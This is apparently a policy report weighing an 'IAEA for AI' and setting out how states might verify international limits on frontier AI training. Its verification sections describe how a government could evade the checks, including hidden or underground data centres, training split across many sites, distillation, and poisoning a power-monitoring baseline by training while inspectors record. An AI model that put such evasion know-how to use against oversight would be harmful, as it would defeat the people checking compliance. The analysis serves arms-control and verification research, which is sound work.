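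The agency has more than 200 safety standards on accidents and radiation. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that they do not bind states, which use them in different ways. The main exception in the agency's Statute covers its own operations and projects that use its help. Some separate treaties are binding, including those on early warning and mutual assistance that governments adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Otherwise, the standards rely on expert agreement, national regulators and review by other countries.

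A network of AI institutes comparing test methods would be much closer to the IAEA's safety standards than to its safeguards. It could do useful work, but it couldn't tell the United States or China whether the other country's labs were keeping an agreement.

### The nuclear powers and China's terms

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the US, Russia, the UK, France and China. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but all five have made "voluntary offers", in which a government lists certain civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* explains that the five made these offers because countries without the bomb complained that being inspected would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The offers were never meant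 to limit the five countries' weapons programs.

China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, almost twenty years after its first nuclear test, and has been on the Board ever since, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*. In the 1980s it sold nuclear materials to South Africa, India, Pakistan and Argentina without requiring the buyers to place them under safeguards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Changing Nuclear Posture*. China had no duty to open any of its own nuclear plants to inspection. In 1985 it surprised the other delegates in Vienna by offering to open some of its civilian plants, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*.

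China took on further commitments slowly. Its safeguards agreement took effect in September 1989, and it joined the NPT in 1992. Its additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, took effect in March 2002. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that China was the first of the five nuclear powers to complete the legal steps for its protocol. But the ministry describes modest terms, under which the government has offered "some nuclear facilities".

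This history gives Lehane some support. China joined the IAEA with a seat on the Board and few obligations, then accepted more over 18 years, so early membership on easy terms may be worth having. But China already had nuclear weapons when it joined, and if it took as long to accept obligations under a frontier AI body, the models that worried the body's founders would be long obsolete by then.

A body led by the US and China would also have to settle whether its leading members face the same inspections as everyone else, which the IAEA never did. If it copied the IAEA's voluntary offers, it would have firm inspection rights in countries without frontier labs but would depend on invitations in the two countries with the most advanced ones. If it applied the same duties to everybody, the US and China would have to accept more intrusive inspection than either accepts from the IAEA. The precedents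 for that come from arms control. Under treaties such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and each side accepted this because it got the same access in return. An arrangement that inspected China but exempted the US would be harder to get accepted than the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

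Iraq badly embarrassed the agency. It belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities in the 1980s without reporting a serious problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far broader powers, and they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a complex the agency had already been inspecting. Inspectors had mainly been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, and had few ways to check whether they were complete.

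The agency began a reform program in 1993, which led to the model additional protocol in 1997. Under a protocol, inspectors can look for undeclared activity as well as check a country's accounts of its nuclear material. Each country decides whether to accept one, and by July 2021, 131 of the 177 countries with comprehensive agreements in force had done so, according to the IAEA. Similarly, an AI inspector who visits only the data centers on a government's list can't rule out others.

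In North Korea, inspectors did catch the cheating. This gave other governments time to act, but the response was up to them. In 1992 the inspectors' samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked for a special inspection, which it may do when routine visits and other information aren't enough for it to do its job. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the US. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

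Iran's case is still open. The Board first reported it to the Security Council in 2006, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities, and a series of UN sanctions followed. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes how the 2015 nuclear deal suspended them and how they returned in 2025. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the US joined in. (The Arms Control Association mentions only a finding in June 2026, which it attributes to Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors. The earlier date matters because it shows that the Board had ruled against Iran before the attacks.)

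Until then the agency had closely tracked Iran's most sensitive declared material. It put the stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60%, so it would contain roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer establish the stock's size or location.

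On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against, and both have vetoes on the council, so the Arms Control Association thinks action there is unlikely. Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible", and Iran's president offered verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November the agency was also concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect. The agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites by 19 November.

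Vetoes would be a bigger problem for an AI body that sent its worst cases to the Security Council than they are for the IAEA. China can veto action against Iran to protect a friendly country. In a dispute over a frontier model, the accused country would probably be China or the US, and either could veto action against itself.

Iran's experience may also make governments more cautious about declaring what they have. A register of the largest data centers would help inspectors, but also anyone planning to attack the sites. That worry is plausible, since Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, propose that rivals deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI projects.

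### How much of the analogy survives

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early academic paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, divided the work among four possible bodies rather than copying the IAEA directly. The first would build scientific consensus, the second would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, the third would spread access to advanced AI, and the fourth would conduct safety research. Hatz found that many later writers also preferred to combine parts of several institutions. They disagree mostly about whether inspections can work.

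*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, raises the most serious objection, which is that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the nuclear material that safeguards track. Unless advocates solve this, it argues, they will copy the institution "without its epistemic foundation", meaning without its way of establishing the facts. Nuclear accounting works because material taken from a plant is missing from the plant's inventory. Stealing an AI model means copying a file, which leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

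Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the best reply to this. A finished model is software, but training one takes a huge, expensive and visible industrial plant. Belfield expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrow. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each export-controlled nuclear-related good has 6 to 59. An agency could therefore monitor training somewhat as the IAEA monitors enrichment.

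The reply addresses training but not the copying of trained models, and even for training it depends on compute remaining a good guide to danger. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now, but a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations, which several governments had adopted when Belfield was writing, can become outdated because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. Nobody has an AI equivalent of the significant quantity that is likely to hold for decades. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken the proposal. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no real counterpart to the release of a trained model.

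The IAEA already oversees private companies, so the fact that companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb, matters less than critics suggest. Private companies run nuclear power plants in several countries. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which require the companies to keep accounts and admit inspectors. Its Statute also forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets they learn on the job. An AI agency could use the same arrangement if national law compelled companies to cooperate. The American testing arrangements of 2026 were voluntary, so Washington would have had to change its own rules before it could promise inspections to anyone else. The companies' power is a bigger worry than their private ownership, because they could influence the agency meant to regulate them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the risk that industry will capture a new regulator, and OpenAI, which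 would itself be regulated, is helping to design this one.

The difference in uses is harder to deal with. Nuclear technology has fairly few civilian uses, and few of those need highly enriched uranium, so a large stock is suspicious in itself. AI models have thousands of legitimate uses, and the same capability can serve both defense and attack. The Mythos model found flaws in software for its owners to repair, but it could have found them for an attacker. If inspectors had to certify that a model would not "further any military purpose", in the Statute's language, they could pass hardly any models. Belfield sensibly replaces that test with whether a developer is building or releasing frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way. This is workable in principle, but inspectors would have to judge safety rather than account for materials, and their findings would be easier to dispute.

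Several writers in Hatz's review also note that nuclear diplomacy followed Hiroshima, and that governments have no comparable agreement about AI. Belfield thinks that tests of new models can supply some of the evidence for one. Test results put less pressure on governments than the destruction of a city, but Hiroshima did not produce agreement either. The Baruch Plan failed, and the NPT took effect 25 years after the bombing. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. On that view, the US and China need a shared interest in restraint more than a demonstration of the danger. They might share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from criminals, which would not require either country to stop competing for the lead in AI.

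Belfield also proposes a step-by-step route, which accounts of Lehane's briefing did not include. The institutes would begin by testing new models and sharing the results. Governments would then turn common methods into agreed safeguards at international summits. Next they would check whether companies had published the documents they had promised, and only later try out audits and inspections of data centers. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards for research reactors and small power reactors. Writing in September 2024, Belfield expected the whole process to take years or decades.

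To get countries to join, Belfield proposes a second agreement, modeled on the NPT, that would require a country to meet the agency's standards before it could import advanced chips. This would restore the original nuclear bargain, in which governments accepted inspectors because they wanted reactors. It might work for most countries, but a US-led body could offer China chips only if the US relaxed its export controls. Altman's July op-ed similarly offered access to models for those who follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), but that is less attractive to a country that builds its own.

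## Checking whether countries keep rules on AI

A country could break an agreement on AI in several ways. It could train a model in a secret data center, or use a declared one to train a larger model than it admits to. It could skip a required safety test. It could also set its existing models to work on AI research, and then there might be no single large training run for inspectors to find.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce the inspectors' job to four checks. Companies and governments declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then check that the chips did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared chips. Even perfect monitoring of every known data center would do little to catch cheating in a hidden one, and a cheater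 will choose the check that is easiest to beat, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

Current law is not much of a starting point for checking compliance. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order required reports on the largest training runs until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

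### How big a secret training run would be

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations and a country wants to carry one out in secret. An advanced AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that speed. One chip would then need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days, so the country could finish in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the chips alone would cost about $870 million.

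Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts, so this site would need roughly 29 megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so although 10,000 chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only about 3% of small and midsize commercial buildings in the US have a cooling tower. One program the paper cites for finding data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

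The size of a banned run therefore matters a great deal. The table shows the same calculation for other limits, assuming that training takes 100 days and nobody tries to hide it.

| Training run | Chips needed | Power | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.3 MW | Poor; the chips would fit in about three shipping containers |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 3 MW | Low; the cooling equipment looks ordinary |
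| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 29 MW | Good |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | 290 MW | Very good |

Published proposals cover this whole range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China and a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit at 10²⁷. The stricter limit would cover a larger number of dangerous models, but inspectors would have to look for sites a thousand times smaller. Under any limit, a cheat could also use a smaller site by training for longer. Over 300 days, the run of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 9,600 chips and draw just under 10 megawatts.

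### Finding the chips

A chip registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to a known data center, and inspectors would check a random sample to confirm that the chips were where their owners said. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new chips because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

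Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. That is more than 30 times the number the example requires, although those chips probably have many different owners.

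Registered chips can also be moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study from the think tank IAPS, describes a location check that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The check reveals little about chips in transit or storage. Video tours cost less than in-person visits, but a host could stage the tour or fake the footage with AI.

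Site visits could start almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that these visits require access to the building but no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and look for hidden rooms during construction. They would learn where the chips were, but not what the chips were computing. They would also need some reason to suspect an undeclared site before they could ask to see it.

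Satellites can supply that reason without the host's permission. Electricity records can too, if the utility cooperates, because data centers use large amounts of power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and US officials have identified 137 such mines. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as AI training.

A government that is determined to hide a data center can put it underground, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. For this reason Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 29,000-chip site falls within that range. It is hard to hide, and a government would be taking a serious risk by trying, but inspectors couldn't promise to find it. (The 10,000-chip figure rests on one public analysis, and intelligence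 agencies may do better.)

### Checking what the chips are doing

The most direct method is to have each chip record and report its own use. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the company designed the counters for fixing faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. One proposal would instead put about 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip, which would stop it working once it had used up a licensed amount of computing. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the chip. Nobody has published a working prototype of such a system. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work started now, enough would be in use by the early 2030s at best.

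Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features on current chips would survive an attack by a government, since researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar ones. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion, and the total would probably be much higher now, since Epoch AI counts 20 million chips.

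Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can attach them to existing chips. One type records samples of the data that chips exchange. Another measures electricity use, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the second type by using a sensor to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a chip while it idled, answered queries and trained models. A statistical model learned the patterns of the permitted work, which was idling and answering queries. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When short periods of training alternated with permitted work, the model detected all 188 training periods, typically within three seconds.

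It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 29,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would then have to combine the readings somehow. More seriously, if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the "permitted" work, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later without any sign of trouble.

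Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. A sensor on each rack would be cheaper but less accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a whole data center connects to the outside world. This would provide evidence of what the declared chips had done, but the paper does not address undeclared chips.

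Inspectors could also ask for proof that a declared training run happened as described. The developer would keep the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inspectors would choose a few stretches at random, rerun the training from one snapshot on computers both sides trusted, and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. Scher and Thiergart say this can check practically everything about a run. But a developer might invent records that pass the test, and honest records of one run don't rule out a second. Individual chips could save snapshots of their own memory to tie the records to the hardware. Scher and Thiergart think this is one to five years away.

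Newer work aims to reduce the computation such proofs require. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a certificate that a developer sends to a public website during training, so that an outsider can check the run without repeating all of it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. These proofs could stop a company from having inspectors test a safe model while it sells a different one, but they can't improve the test itself. MIRI, a research institute that favors a halt to superintelligence, warns in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

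### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects employ many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centers. Inspectors could interview employees separately and compare their accounts. Whistleblower programs could offer rewards, anonymity and regular in-person meetings with inspectors, which would make it hard for an employer to cut off contact.

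These methods are cheap and could begin soon. They also strengthen the technical checks, since tampering with thousands of sensors takes accomplices, who might talk. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team, and it might punish relatives of anyone who spoke up. AI is also reducing the number of people a project needs. National intelligence agencies, which have often told the IAEA about violations, could fill some of the gap, but evidence from spies is hard to show to other governments.

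### Why a limit on compute weakens

All of this assumes that a large training run remains a good sign of a dangerous model. If better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, a country could train the model in the example on about 2,900 chips using 3 megawatts. The agreement could lower its limit, but then inspectors would have to find sites too small to stand out. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

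A developer could also split the training run across many sites. If it used thirty sites with about 1,000 chips each, each site would use roughly 1 megawatt, and its cooling units would look from above like those on a hospital or supermarket. Training this way is slower because the sites must keep exchanging updates, but engineers are finding ways to reduce this communication. A sensible rule would count all the linked sites as one run. Chip registries and whistleblowers would still help enforce it, but satellites would not help much.

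Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way around the computing threshold. The new model benefits from the computing used to train the stronger one, but its own total can stay below the threshold. Inspectors would need to know where the training data came from as well as how many operations the run used.

Much of a model's ability may also come from further training after the initial run, or from letting it compute for longer before it answers. A limit that covers only initial training would miss both. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By the arithmetic above, that would take 29 chips running for 100 days, which no satellite could detect. Computing for longer before answering involves no training and might look like ordinary customer use.

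AI-driven research is even harder to define. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, several of whom doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests a more modest first step, in which auditors check how companies divide their compute among AI research, safety research and outside customers. A government that wanted to slow automated research could then limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research.

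People would disagree about the categories, since an experiment that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Audited shares would still give governments more information than they have now. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on the research itself, including automated code reviews and sting operations.

### What each side could show the other

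Inspecting a data center is more delicate than inspecting a reactor because an inspector could steal the whole product by copying a model's weights. Training methods are also valuable trade secrets, and the same chips may be used for military work. Each government would also worry that the other's sensors contained hidden transmitters or could shut down the data center.

The best proposed solution is a small, jointly secured group of computers. The inspecting country would supply and guard the machines, and the host would control everything that left the room. The host would load its model, the machines would run the agreed test, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related approach with Anthropic, using chip features that keep data encrypted while a test runs. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors with simple, open designs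 that both countries examine in advance, and letting the host take some of them apart.

The US and China could plausibly begin by exchanging lists of large civilian data centers and letting inspectors count chips, read power meters and check seals. A data center's location is much less sensitive than its contents, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Either country would find it much harder to accept the other's devices on its internal networks, and direct access to model weights seems out of the question.

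Military sites are the biggest gap. If the agreement exempted them, a government could move a forbidden run onto a base, but demanding full access would probably end the negotiations. One compromise would be to cap the number of chips at military sites and let inspectors count them without seeing what they are used for, which would limit cheating but not rule it out. Rules on AI in weapons would be harder still. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

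The two countries might also prefer to send their own inspectors. In a comparison of past inspection arrangements, Uppsala University (2026) found that states most often inspected each other, rather than creating a new organization or using an existing one. That doesn't fit neatly with an IAEA-style body, though such a body could set the methods and hear disputes. Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to work together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) call for research on tools that both countries can trust, and acknowledge that current methods vary in maturity.

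### Is any of this ready?

Sceptics have a strong case. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, including reliable metering on the chip and proof of training, were the least developed. Chip production may be less concentrated by the time these methods are available, which would make them harder to introduce everywhere. Flaws in the silicon also can't be fixed with a later software update. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that governments wanting an immediate pause in training would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance.

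Countries could make an agreement before they can detect every violation. If three independent checks each had an even chance of exposing a violation, a country that cheated would get past all three only one time in eight. Real checks aren't fully independent, because a government that can silence its engineers can probably interfere with its electricity records too. Still, a moderate chance of exposure may be enough to deter cheating when the gain is small.

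Governments can also choose rules that they have the tools to check. Inspectors can tell whether a data center is switched off much more easily than they can tell what it is training. Between those extremes, *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes a rule that lets chips run only approved, finished models from one that permits training up to a limit. The first rule is probably easier to check, but it would stop all training on the monitored chips, including harmless work. A first US–China agreement could require less than either rule, with only a register of the largest data centers, advance notice of very large runs, and proof that named tests took place. A country could still hide a site, but it would gain less by doing so than by cheating on a complete halt.

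The cost of monitoring matters more when limits on AI are stricter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At first the rival would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs closer monitoring, which costs more. In the paper's example, the pause stops being worth the expense after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, so they aren't forecasts, but they give governments a reason to pay for better monitoring tools before negotiating a pause.

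In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends that the US and China prepare verification measures together, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical skills to carry them out.

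## The US standards center and the network of AI safety institutes

CAISI and the network of AI safety institutes, which Lehane proposed to connect, were both already operating in 2026. CAISI had tested dozens of AI models, and the network's ten members, including the US, were comparing test methods. But CAISI can't order an AI company to do anything, the network can't give orders to anyone, and China is not a member of the network.

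### An office with three names

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards.

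In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that earlier officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and wanted the center to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. It stayed within NIST and became the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Testing continued under the new name, though many people had expected it to end.

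CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the office's third name. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House unveiled an executive order on the subject on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties. The center helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of American "adversaries", looking for backdoors and foreign influence. Abroad, it is supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American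 technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

No law sets out these duties, so a commerce secretary can change them, as Lutnick did. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the bill would raise the office's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Another draft would have authorized $100 million.

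CAISI's current budget is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, because CAISI was also drawing on a $10 million loan spread over two years. Spending all $10 million of the annual budget on H100 chips at $30,000 each would buy about 330. Britain's institute also has more than three times as many staff. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported.

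CAISI also lacks a permanent director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after he had spent four days in the job. Transformer linked his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall took over and resigned in July, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman was still running both NIST and CAISI in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by then the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence CAISI's findings, though others thought that being closer to the president might bring in more money.

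### What CAISI can ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, eight days before Lehane's briefing, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) had reported an earlier deal with xAI in March 2025. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

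NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that these agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, because a model that refuses to design a weapon may still be able to do so, and testers want to learn what would happen if someone got past the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

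CAISI can't require a company to hand over a model, delay its release, or fix what the testers find. Transformer wrote in July that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The government as a whole can stop a model. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but CAISI, an office of the same department, had only a marginal role in that decision. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, with little effect on the outcome.

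The executive order of 2 June gave the lead on early access to frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It left NIST, which houses CAISI, with a consultative role. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, found it unclear whether the new arrangement would connect with CAISI's testing or operate separately.

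Later that month, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the matter in a 26 June letter to two White House officials. NIST still released an assessment of a Chinese model on 17 July, but in November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. If CAISI can't publish, it has little to offer a network whose members learn from each other's results.

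### Testing DeepSeek and Z.ai

CAISI needs an American company's permission to test an unreleased model. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI can test those without the developer's permission. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and two more assessments of Chinese models in 2026.

The Commerce Department estimate that Chinese AI was about eight months behind comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May. CAISI ran the model on servers it rented and gave it nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the sets were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on their answers. CAISI chose all nine sets before it saw the results.

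It then combined the scores using a method from school testing, item response theory. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most other models fail. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

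CAISI converted the gap in points into months by finding the American model with a similar score, GPT-5, which was released about eight months before V4. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with models only two months old.

The second report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covered a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and closer still in hacking. The table shows the percentage scores of both Chinese models and GPT-5.5.

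| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 32 (estimated) | 39 |
| Building working exploits (ExploitBench) | 41 | Not reported | 21 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79 | 46 | Not reported |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 74 | 75 |
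| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 97 | 99 |

On the last three tests the Chinese models are within eight points of GPT-5.5, so most of the gap comes from hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. Another reasonable choice of tests would give a different number of months. CAISI also gave its five subjects equal weight, so among the nine current tests ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. One of DeepSeek's worst scores, for hacking puzzles, was an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

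Some of the drop from eight months to six may also come from a change of tests, because the GLM-5.2 report has no abstract reasoning category, where DeepSeek had done badly. Both comparisons use American models that the public could already buy. The American lead is longer if one counts models such as Mythos Preview, which scored 57 on ExploitBench, almost three times GLM-5.2's score.

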